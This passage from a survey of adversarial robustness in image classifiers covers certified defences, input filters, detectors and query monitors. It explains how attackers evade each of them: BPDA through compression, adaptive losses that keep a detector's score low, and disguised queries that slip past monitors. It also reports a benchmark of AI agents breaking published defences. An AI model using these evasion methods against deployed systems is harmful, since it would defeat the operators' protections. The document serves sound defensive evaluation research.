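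Interval arithmetic takes little more computation than an ordinary prediction, but its bounds are loose because it does not track how neurons are related. Suppose two neurons both copy a pixel value between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that the box of possible values grows with every layer. In a deep network with ordinary training, it usually becomes too wide to certify anything.

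Certified training therefore includes the bounds in the loss. Adversarial training minimises an underestimate of the worst-case loss, because PGD may miss the worst perturbation, while IBP training minimises an overestimate. The best recent methods mix the two. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of the PGD and IBP losses, and SABR computes intervals only for a small box around a PGD example. Oddly, methods with tighter bounds produce worse networks. Melis and colleagues cite research that attributes this to a less smooth loss, which is harder to minimise.

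### Exact verification

Interval bounds can fail to certify an image even when no adversarial example exists. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that none exists or finds one.

Branch-and-bound verification relies on the fact that each ReLU neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the verifier knows which neurons do which, the network is a linear function and easy to check. Interval-like bounds first settle many of the neurons. For each of the others, the verifier can split the problem into two cases, compute tighter bounds for each, discard the cases it has proved safe and split the rest again. With 20 unsettled neurons there are up to about a million cases, and with 100 up to about 10³⁰. Good bounds remove most of them early, but the problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

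In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) used the verifier α,β-CROWN on small convolutional networks. Checking their MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, after which an image counted as uncertified. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the comparison between networks unchanged. Speed is important enough that researchers hold an annual contest for verifiers, whose 2026 results appear in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues.

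### Lipschitz-limited networks

A third approach limits how sensitive the network can be anywhere. A network F has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some ℓ2 distance never moves the list of scores by more than L times that distance. The lead of one class over another can then shrink by at most √2 · L per unit of distance, which gives the certificate:

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

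If L = 1 and the lead is 0.9, R is 0.64. Computing R takes one forward pass and no random sampling, so an unlucky set of samples can't make the result wrong.

The lead is a poor guide to robustness unless L is also known. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary network had a lead of 10.2, but changing the image by about 0.07 in ℓ2 norm erased it. A network limited to L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

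Computing L exactly is NP-hard even for two layers. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound, but it is usually too high, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. Ten layers that can each double a distance, for example, give a bound of 1,024. Designers therefore give every layer a constant of 1, so that the product is still 1 at any depth. The standard tool is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Training must then produce large leads under this constraint, usually with a loss that penalises any lead below a set size.

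The constraint rules out some of the most successful designs, including standard transformers, whose attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead combines orthogonal matrices with a step that shifts parts of the internal representation sideways by one position. Both operations preserve the representation's length. This design made it possible to train networks with up to two billion weights.

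A Lipschitz limit gives a certificate only if it holds everywhere. Khan and colleagues train their prototype classifiers with a penalty on excessive stretching, but apply it only at randomly sampled points, so they describe the resulting robustness as empirical, not certified.

Software errors can invalidate a guarantee even when the theorem behind it is correct. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a flawed certifier certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although many had adversarial examples within that distance. Errors can also come from estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant. A common method approaches the true value from below, so if the program stops it early, L is too small and every certified radius is too large.

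### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

On CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues reached 64.5% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. At 8/255, their best result and the best earlier ones were all about 35%. Even plain interval bound propagation (IBP), which dates from the late 2010s, matched the newer methods at this larger radius. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, they got worse results.

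At 8/255, accuracy under attack for MeanSparse, the best adversarially trained model, is about 40 points higher. One might suppose that the certified networks are nearly as robust and that the proofs are too weak to show it. Attacks on the certified networks mostly rule this out:

| CIFAR-10 model, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 93.6% | – | 75.28% |
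| ResNet-18, plain adversarial training | 85.04% | – | 44.28% |
| SABR | 51.67% | 34.47% | 38.77% |
| MTL-IBP | 54.34% | 32.33% | 38.06% |
| IBP | 48.04% | 33.63% | 36.93% |

Kaulen and colleagues used a fast, incomplete verifier for the last three networks. The networks' certified accuracy is still only three to six points below their accuracy under attack, so a perfect verifier could add little. They are less robust partly because training for tight bounds restricts what they can learn, which also explains their low clean accuracy. Scale also contributes to the gap, since MeanSparse is a far larger network trained on many generated images. Under attack, the smaller ResNet-18 is only 5.5 to 7.4 points more accurate than the certified networks.

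The choice of verifier matters more at small radii. At a radius of 2/255, the fast verifier gave MTL-IBP a certified accuracy of 50.09%, while accuracy under attack was 68.76%. Exact verification of a network trained with the same settings gave a certified accuracy of 63.24%.

The strongest recent ℓ2 results without sampling come from LipNeXt:

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | The same length spread evenly | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
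|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 0.65/255 per value | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 1.3/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 1.9/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 0.09/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 0.66/255 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 model used generated training images, as the best adversarially trained models do. Its clean accuracy is close to theirs, so a guarantee at a small radius no longer requires giving up much clean accuracy. RobustBench's ℓ2 tests use a radius of 0.5, slightly larger than 108/255, so its figures are not directly comparable.

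On ImageNet, LipNeXt does much better than earlier Lipschitz networks but still worse than randomised smoothing. Cohen and colleagues used smoothing in 2019 to reach 37% certified accuracy at a radius of 1, though they tested only 500 images, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong because the method relies on random sampling.

### Certified defences against patches

None of these radii helps against a sticker, whose pixels can change by any amount. Patch defences rely instead on the patch being small. PatchCleanser, the best-known one, covers parts of the image with masks, placed so that at least one mask completely hides any patch of the allowed size:

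1. Classify the image with one mask at each position in turn. If all the labels agree, output that label.
2. If they disagree, take each masked copy with a minority label and add a second mask at every position.
3. If all the doubly masked copies keep that minority label, output it. If no minority label passes this test, output the majority label.

The guarantee holds for an image if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch, one of the first-round masks hides it, and the masked image keeps the correct label wherever the second mask goes. A wrong label cannot pass the second round, because one of the second-round masks also hides the patch and restores the correct label. With 36 mask positions, certifying an image requires checking 630 pairs.

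*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser has 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet, against a square patch that covers 2% of the pixels and can be anywhere in the image. PatchCleanser depends on objects staying recognisable when partly hidden. Traffic signs often do not, because a single mask can hide the small symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. Saxena and Verma (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of signs with an ordinary ResNet-50. Training the network on images covered by pairs of masks, often over the centre of the sign, raised this to 60.0%.

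Against actual patches, the ordinary ResNet-50 with PatchCleanser still had 74.6% accuracy, and the retrained one had 85.7%. The ordinary network's accuracy under attack was 70 points higher than its certified accuracy. Both figures are for the same network, so this gap has a different cause from the ℓ∞ gap. Certification requires the right label under every pair of masks, but an attack can fail even when one pair gives the wrong label. A stronger attack might also have narrowed the gap.

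PatchCleanser's certificate also requires the clean image, which a deployed system may never receive. *MRCert* (2026) presents a masking defence that can certify its answer for an image that already contains a patch.

### Changes outside the certified distance

A certificate covers images within a set distance of the original, but that distance doesn't measure how visible a change is to people. In the experiment by Sen and colleagues, people only just noticed a uniform shift towards grey. On a 224 × 224 image, that shift has an ℓ2 length of about 13, some 20 times the radius of 0.64 in the smoothing example. A recoloured or slightly rotated photograph can be just as far away and still show the same object. The model may classify such images correctly, but the certificate doesn't cover them. The unrestricted attacks in SCOOTER make changes of this kind, and some of them often fooled a model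 trained to resist noise of 4/255.

A certified radius can also be too large. Some attacked CIFAR-10 images within 8/255 of the original no longer look like the original class, but a certificate at that radius would guarantee that the classifier still gives them the old label.

Certificates can use other distances, such as LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to people. Khan and colleagues describe an earlier prototype classifier with 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% certified accuracy in LPIPS distance on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.8% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. A guarantee in LPIPS distance is closer to what people see, but its value depends on how well LPIPS matches human perception.

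## Defences that clean, transform or screen the input

Retraining a large classifier is expensive, and a company that uses someone else's model may not be able to do it at all. Some defences therefore leave the classifier as it is and work on the images that people send to it. There are four main kinds:

| Defence | What enters | What happens | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | one image | compression, blurring or a similar step, then classification | the attacker includes the step in the search |
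| Diffusion purification | one image | a generative model cleans the image, then classification | the attacker computes the right gradient and allows for randomness |
| Detection | one image | a program scores the image and rejects it if the score is too high | the attacker keeps the score low |
| Query monitoring | all the images from one user | a program compares each image with earlier ones and blocks users who send many similar images | the attacker sends few images, or different-looking ones |

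### Compression, blurring and other transformations

If g is the transformation and f the classifier, the whole system computes f(g(x)) for an input x. The transformation should remove the perturbation but keep the object recognisable. A blur, for example, might replace each value with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it. If an attacker has moved neighbouring values up and down by ε in a chessboard pattern, that average changes by only ε/9. But if the attacker moves the whole block up by ε, the average also moves up by ε. An attacker who knows about the blur can therefore choose a smoother perturbation that survives it.

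In 2017, Chuan Guo and three co-authors argued that JPEG compression is a very effective defence, according to *Keep It Real*, a study of compression-based defences by Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025). Also in 2017, Richard Shin and Dawn Song bypassed this defence by replacing JPEG's rounding with a smooth approximation, which let them compute gradients through the compression.

Räber and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, which had 70.3% accuracy on compressed but unattacked images. PGD at 4/255 lowered this only to 65.7% when they computed the gradient on the classifier alone. When they included the compression in the gradient, accuracy fell to 8.7% after ten steps and, in a separate test with 400 steps, to 0.3%.

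### Why gradient masking makes weak tests look good

Some transformations protect a classifier mainly by making the gradient useless to an attacker. If a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth, for example, 0.52 and 0.521 both become 0.5, so the slope is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But a budget of 8/255 allows the attacker to raise 0.52 to 0.551, which rounds to 0.6. The adversarial example still exists, and the rounding has enlarged the change from 0.031 to 0.1. A gradient-based test would miss it and give a high robust accuracy.

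Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three forms of this problem and a remedy for each:

| Form | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | a step such as rounding has no useful slope | run the step as usual, but compute the gradient through a smooth substitute |
| Stochastic gradients | the defence makes random choices on each run | average the gradient over many runs |
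| Vanishing or exploding gradients | the defence runs a network many times in sequence | search over a different variable that avoids the long calculation |

Attackers can get around shattered gradients with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces the transformation g with a differentiable substitute when computing gradients. Most transformations barely change the image, so the simplest substitute is to leave it unchanged. The attacker computes g(x), finds the classifier's gradient at that point, and uses it to change x. In the rounding example, the classifier's gradient at 0.5 might be positive, meaning that a higher value raises the loss. The attacker then keeps increasing the original value until it passes 0.55.

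Räber and colleagues found an extreme case of masking in Hyperprior, a neural network that compresses images. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD at 4/255, depending on how they computed the gradient:

| Gradient computed through | JPEG | Hyperprior |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | 70.3% | 78.7% |
| the classifier only | 65.7% | 48.8% |
| the classifier and the defence | 8.7% | 78.8% |
| the classifier and a network trained to imitate the defence | 5.2% | 1.0% |

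Nearly every attack on Hyperprior succeeded when it used the gradient of the imitation network. Hyperprior's own gradient was useless for attacks, since replacing it with random numbers made little difference to the result. A test that used only that gradient would therefore wrongly suggest that Hyperprior stops every attack.

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking:

- a one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps;
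- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one;
- an attack with no limit on size does not reach 100% success;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Hyperprior shows the last of these clearly. Its accuracy was still 77.8% after 400 steps at 16/255, a budget at which every other defence in the same test had almost completely failed. But some defences mask gradients without showing any of the five signs, so Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticised researchers for treating the absence of all five as proof that a defence is sound. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case.

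### The record of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine had claimed robustness to white-box attacks without proving it. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets that the designers had chosen. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for the six, which included the transformations by Chuan Guo and his co-authors. The partly broken defence kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

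After that, researchers who proposed a defence usually tried to break it with adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 more defences from leading conferences, whose creators had all attempted such tests. No single method would have worked on all 13, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need careful tuning to each defence.

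By 2025, researchers had shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences were ineffective. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them. Part of the reason, as Athalye and colleagues pointed out, is that an attacker needs to find only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that none exists. Designers also have little incentive to spend months trying to defeat their own defences.

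### What a fair test requires

The usual guide to testing defences is the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), the checklist includes using adaptive attacks, trying a varied set of attacks and checking that each attack has converged. AutoAttack automates much of this, as its test of 49 defences showed, but it cannot adapt to an unusual defence.

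For defences that act on the input, the failures above suggest some more specific requirements:

1. The attacker knows the whole system, including any filter, detector or threshold, and attacks all of it together.
2. If part of the system has no useful gradient, the attacker tries substitutes for it and at least one attack that needs no gradient.
3. If the system is random, the attacker averages over many runs, and the researchers state how many attempts an attacker gets.
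4. The attack continues until extra steps and restarts stop helping.
5. The results include the cost to ordinary users, in lost accuracy or in rejected images.

The success rate of an attack on a randomised defence can depend heavily on the number of attempts. If the defence mislabels an attacked image on 30% of runs, an attacker who can submit the image five times has an 83% chance of at least one success. Taking a majority vote over five independent runs would cut the chance of an error on a single submission to 16%, but would require five times as much computation.

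### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion purifier adds enough random noise to the image to mask a faint perturbation. A diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, filling in natural-looking detail, and the classifier labels the result. The perturbation remains if the defender adds too little noise, but too much may cause the model to generate a different object.

Weili Nie and colleagues proposed the best-known version in 2022. It is hard to test because it combines randomness with a very long calculation, so an attacker faces both stochastic gradients and vanishing or exploding ones. The next year, Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim developed a stronger attack on it and proposed an improved purifier. Räber and colleagues quote their ImageNet results for ten steps of PGD at 4/255:

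| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues' purifier | 75.5% | 38.7% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 66.2% | 42.2% |
| An adversarially trained network from 2019 | 62.4% | 33.2% |

Lee and Kim's advantage over the older purifier is small and comes with a nine-point loss of ordinary accuracy. They tested their purifier only with the attack that had defeated the older one, and did not design a new attack for it. Räber and colleagues ran a small test of their own at 8/255, in which the attack succeeded about 72% of the time and left accuracy at around 20%. Part of that drop comes from doubling the budget, so the test doesn't show how much of the 42.2% accuracy at 4/255 would remain under a better attack.

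*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate robustness, reports that Kassis and colleagues found two problems in 2025 with earlier tests of diffusion purification. The tests had computed the gradients through the diffusion model incorrectly, and they had often purified each image only once. When Kassis and colleagues corrected both problems, the defence's robustness collapsed, even for versions that take a majority vote. A separate study, DiffHammer, reached the same conclusion.

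Slow testing helps explain why the errors lasted. Lee and Kim's purifier takes more than 60 minutes to clean 100 images on a consumer graphics card, or about 36 seconds per image. An attack with ten steps and 20 random runs per step would need 200 purifications per image, which would take about two hours, not counting the time to compute gradients. An attacker with one valuable target might accept that, but few researchers could run such an attack on thousands of test images.

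The attacker may not need to know which purifier is in use, since Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that perturbations computed through one stand-in filter usually work against other filters.

### Compression that invents realistic detail

Räber and colleagues also tested compression networks trained to make their output look realistic. Where an ordinary compressor might turn a tree's leaves into a green smear, these networks generate plausible leaves that differ from those in the original photograph.

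They compared networks that came in a less realistic and a more realistic version. These are the ResNet-50 accuracies under the strongest attack they tried on each:

| Compressor | Without attack: less realistic | More realistic | 4/255: less realistic | More realistic | 8/255: less realistic | More realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior and HiFiC | 78.7% | 61.5% | 1.0% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
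| MRIC | 52.8% | 63.1% | 26.7% | 39.0% | 12.2% | 21.1% |
| CRDR | 46.0% | 61.7% | 16.3% | 34.5% | 8.6% | 21.2% |

The realistic versions did better in every comparison. For MRIC and CRDR, this is partly because the classifier also recognised their output better when there was no attack. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because the realistic version of CRDR also kept a larger share of its ordinary accuracy at 4/255 (56%, compared with 35% for the less realistic version).

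Räber and colleagues suggest two reasons. Realistic images resemble the classifier's training photographs, whereas compression artefacts make images less like them and can cause errors by themselves. The invented detail may also cover what remains of the perturbation. They argue that gradient masking is not the cause, because making CRDR more realistic did not make its loss more irregular. However, both versions had a loss about six times as irregular as the undefended classifier's, so both may involve some masking.

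The figures in the table are also too high. Most of the attacks had only ten steps, and CRDR's accuracy kept falling when they had more:

| PGD steps at 4/255 | CRDR, less realistic | CRDR, more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

Realism still more than doubled the accuracy after 400 steps, so the effect seems real. But 19.2% is far below the 71% that the best adversarially trained ImageNet models keep at the same budget. Räber and colleagues also added CRDR to 11 such models from RobustBench, and it lowered the accuracy of all of them. The diffusion results quoted above also come from ten-step attacks, so they may be too high for the same reason.

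### Detectors

A detector only has to identify and reject attacked images, which sounds easier than labelling them correctly. Typical detectors look for unusual activity inside the classifier, or slightly blur or pad the image and check whether the label changes.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten detectors and evaded all of them. Many failed even against attackers who did not know that a detector was there. An attacker who does know can include it in the loss:

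maximise J(x + δ, y) − c · max(D(x + δ) − τ, 0), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

D is the detector's score and τ is the threshold above which it rejects an image. The second term is zero while the score stays below the threshold, so the attacker looks for an image that is both misclassified and accepted. Carlini and Wagner concluded that adversarial examples need not have the properties researchers had thought typical of them.

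Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a theoretical reason to doubt strong claims about detection. Suppose a system accepts a clean image x and labels it correctly. Suppose also that for any image within ε of x, it either gives the right label or rejects the image. One can then build a classifier that is robust within ε/2 and never rejects anything:

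1. Take the image to be classified, x′, which an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from x.
2. Search every image within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts.
3. Output the label of that image.

The search always finds an image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x′ and therefore within ε of x. Since the detector accepted that image, its label must be correct.

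This classifier would be far too slow to use. With 8-bit CIFAR-10 images and a search radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values could take up to nine levels, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ images to check. The proof therefore leaves open whether a fast robust detector could exist without a fast robust classifier. It is mainly useful for checking published claims. A CIFAR-10 detector that kept 90% accuracy at 16/255 would imply a classifier with 90% at 8/255, but the best known model has about 75%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed.

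### VoteAlign, a detector from 2026

*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) describes a detector for CLIP that uses the internal responses CLIP already computes for each image. Three small networks each score these responses for signs of an attack, and the detector averages the scores. It flags the image only if the average is above a threshold and a separate linear classifier agrees. Wan and Yang trained the detector on 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images, then used 50,000 ordinary images to set the threshold, aiming to flag at most 0.1% of ordinary images.

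In the test, VoteAlign wrongly flagged 27 of 100,000 ordinary images, or 0.027%. It caught 99.97% of successful 40-step PGD attacks, missing one in 3,066. The ℓ∞ budget was 3/255, the same as in training. The table shows how it compared with two other detectors:

| Detector | False alarms | Detected: PGD, 40 steps | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend-CLIP | 0.053% | 13.80% | 0.10% | 53.91% | 0.26% |
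| TTP | 0.089% | 95.56% | 99.77% | 59.08% | 99.64% |
| VoteAlign | 0.027% | 99.97% | 100.00% | 99.48% | 100.00% |

However, in all of these attacks, Wan and Yang computed the perturbation only to make CLIP give a wrong label, then ran the detector on the finished image. They never let the attacker target the detector, so the results do not meet the first requirement of a fair test. VoteAlign's score comes from small networks with ordinary gradients, so an attacker who had the weights could add that score to the loss in the way described above.

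A detection rate can depend heavily on the choice of attack, even when the attack does not take the detector into account. In the table, changing APGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR cut TTP's detection rate from 99.77% to 59.08%. VoteAlign did not have this weakness. Detection rates for AutoAttack are close to those for APGD with cross-entropy, probably because that is the first attack in the ensemble and it already succeeds on nearly every image.

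Tramèr's check does not count against VoteAlign. For about 61% of the test images, CLIP's original label was correct and the attack changed it. If VoteAlign's detection rate held against every attack at 3/255, that would therefore imply that a classifier exists with roughly 61% robust accuracy at 1.5/255, which adversarially trained models already exceed at larger perturbation budgets. It is plausible that the detection rate would hold, but nobody has tested it against an attacker who knows about the detector.

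A low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms. If a service receives a million images a day and ten of them are attacks, VoteAlign would catch the ten and also flag about 270 ordinary images.

### Monitors that look for similar queries

Black-box attacks that query the target estimate a gradient by sending many slightly different copies of the same picture. On a 224 × 224 image, two such copies might differ by an ℓ2 distance of 1 or 2, while two unrelated photographs typically differ by 100 or more. This pattern is visible only across multiple images, so a monitor stores a compact fingerprint of each recent image, compares every new image with the stored ones and blocks an account that sends too many near-copies.

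A query monitor most easily spots attacks that need many queries, such as HopSkipJump. Attacks that use a substitute model to save queries are harder to spot, and a transfer attack may need to send only one image. A monitor does nothing against an attacker who has the model's weights and can run the model privately.

An attacker can also spread queries over several accounts. Comparing images across all accounts would counter this but takes more storage and computing. Alternatively, the attacker can rotate and recolour the copies so that their fingerprints no longer match. A looser definition of similarity would counter this but cause more false alarms, since ordinary users also send bursts of nearly identical photographs or consecutive video frames. A fair test must therefore let the attacker adapt to the monitor and include realistic traffic from ordinary users.

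### Planting weak points in a model

A low attack success rate can mean that a model is robust or that the attack is bad. One way to learn more is to plant weak points in the model before testing it. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* does this by changing the labels of a few training images, called canaries:

1. The auditor picks training images that probably lie close to a class boundary, and gives each the label of the most likely wrong class.
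2. The defender trains the model as usual, with these images making up 1% or 5% of the training set.
3. The auditor keeps the canaries for which the model has learned the wrong label.
4. A targeted attack tries to restore the original label within the budget.

With 1% canaries on CIFAR-10, the results at 8/255 were:

| Training method | Success of ordinary targeted attacks | Canaries the model learned | Learned canaries restored |
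|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| TRADES | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

The planted images, or canaries, were much easier to attack than ordinary ones, and attacks on them often needed smaller perturbations. With adversarial training, 61% of the learned canaries returned to their original label at a perturbation size of 4/255. Two methods that looked almost equally robust on ordinary images differed more clearly in the audit.

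But the comparison is less alarming than it looks, because the model had to memorise a wrong label for an image that still looked like its original class. The attack only had to push the prediction back towards the answer that the rest of the training supported. The auditor had also picked images likely to be fragile. The 91% restoration rate therefore reflects the model's weakest points and is a poor guide to the risk to an ordinary photograph.

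The audit is also only a partial check on the attack. A defence that masks its gradients might stop PGD from restoring canaries, and it would then look robust in the audit too. This could affect the lower figure for TRADES, since Talluri cites research showing that TRADES masks gradients under some training settings. To tell masked gradients from real robustness, the auditor would need to plant images known to have an adversarial example within the budget and count how many the attack finds. Purification would be an obvious place to try this, because faulty tests have done the most damage there recently, but the canary study left it to future work.

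With two certified defences, randomised smoothing and a form of interval bounds, no attack restored a canary (a planted image) within its certified radius. However, the guarantees were much weaker for canaries than for ordinary images. With smoothing, the average certified ℓ2 radius for canaries was 0.061, compared with 0.449 for ordinary images.

### AI agents that break defences

Most defences will never be properly tested if adaptive attacks need an expert's attention. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can carry out these attacks. An agent receives a defence's paper and code and has to produce images that defeat the defence. A program then measures the defended model's accuracy on those images, so no human has to judge the result.

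To build the benchmark, they searched almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint site over ten years and narrowed them down to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after hours of work, usually because it depended on outdated software. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 defences from a self-study course, which use the same kinds of ideas but have short, clean code.

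| Agent | Real defences broken | Course exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Best single agent on real defences, March 2025 | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

The last two rows come from the version Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented in July 2025. Opus 4 did only slightly better than the older Claude model on the exercises but broke more than twice as many real defences, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in understanding messy research code rather than in knowing how to attack a defence. Giving an agent the published paper describing a successful attack on a defence did not help it much.

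A successful attack in the benchmark does not always mean the original defence is broken, because some implementations are simplified or use settings the defence's designers would not have chosen. The scores are more than a year old, and AI agents have since become much better at working with unfamiliar code, so they would probably break more of these defences today. In related work on language models, the agents in *Claudini* (2026) invented attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The paper proposes that every new defence should have to withstand this kind of automated search.

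## Which defences cover which kinds of attack

Surveys usually sort defences by when they act or by what they change. A proactive defence, such as adversarial training, prepares the model before any attack, while a reactive one, such as a detector, deals with images as they arrive. Xu, Lu and Wang (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision*, separate defences that improve the model from external ones that process its input. They list five families: adversarial training, robust network design, input transformation, certified defences and voting ensembles. Query monitors fit none of the five because they change the system around the model.

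*A Useful Taxonomy for Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Smith, 2019) describes an older scheme with three groups of defences: gradient masking, robust optimisation (which includes adversarial training and certificates) and detection. Gradient masking fits awkwardly because it is a reason tests fail rather than a way to stop attacks.

None of these groupings shows which attacks a defence stops. Randomised smoothing and PatchCleanser are both certified defences, but smoothing covers faint noise and PatchCleanser covers stickers. The three attack axes are more useful here:

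| Defence | Goals covered | Attackers covered | Changes covered | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, one norm | all | all, including white-box | the norm and size used in training | the attacker makes a larger or different kind of change |
| Training on several kinds of change | all | all | those kinds, usually less well | the attacker finds another kind or combines them |
| Certificates for a norm | all | all | a small radius in one norm | the change exceeds the radius |
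| Patch certificates | all | all | one patch up to a set size | the patch is larger, or the attacker also changes other pixels |
| Compression and blurring | mainly minimum-change | those who ignore the filter | faint, fine-grained noise | the attacker includes the filter in the search |
| Diffusion purification | mainly minimum-change | those without a good gradient | faint noise | the attacker computes the right gradient and averages over runs |
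| Detectors | all | those who ignore the detector | kinds similar to its training examples | the attacker also lowers the detector's score |
| Query monitors | all | those who send many queries | any, if the copies look alike | the attacker uses a transfer attack, has the weights or disguises the queries |
| Ensembles of models | all | mainly transfer attackers | depends on the members | one perturbation fools most members |

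### Attack goals

A model that resists every fixed-budget attack at ε also resists every minimum-change attack up to that size, because both kinds of attack search the same region. Jordan and colleagues describe how to use a Carlini–Wagner attack under a fixed budget by running it as usual and rejecting any image that exceeds the budget. A model that resists all untargeted attacks also resists targeted ones, but the reverse does not hold.

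The attack's goal matters more for filters. A minimum-change attack stops just past the class boundary, so removing a tenth of the perturbation can restore the correct label. In the earlier linear example, a filter would have to remove 69% of the full 8/255 perturbation to restore it. Testing a filter only with minimum-change attacks therefore overstates how well the filter works.

### Attacker knowledge

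If no white-box attacker can find an error within a given perturbation budget, no black-box attacker can either, because none exists. Most filters and detectors may stop black-box attacks without stopping white-box ones, because they protect only against attackers who don't take them into account. Query monitors address only query-based attacks, so they don't protect against transfer attacks.

Smith conjectured that an ensemble of defences with different strengths would be strictly more powerful than any one of them. An earlier paper had found that ensembles of weak defences are not strong, but Smith objected that it had combined only defences of similar types. The conjecture is plausible, but Smith did not test it in the paper, and there is evidence that perturbations often carry over between different filters, so the defences in an ensemble may not fail independently.

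### From one budget to another

Most adversarial training uses a single norm, and *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* shows that this can give little protection against other kinds of attack. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with test budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and about 4.7 for ℓ2. The JPEG attack changes the frequency values stored in a JPEG file rather than changing the pixels directly.

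| Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Warps | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Warps | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 65.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Recolouring | 90.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% |

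The last column shows union accuracy, the share of images that the model still labels correctly under every attack in the set. It cannot be higher than the lowest accuracy under any single attack, and it is usually lower because different attacks succeed on different images.

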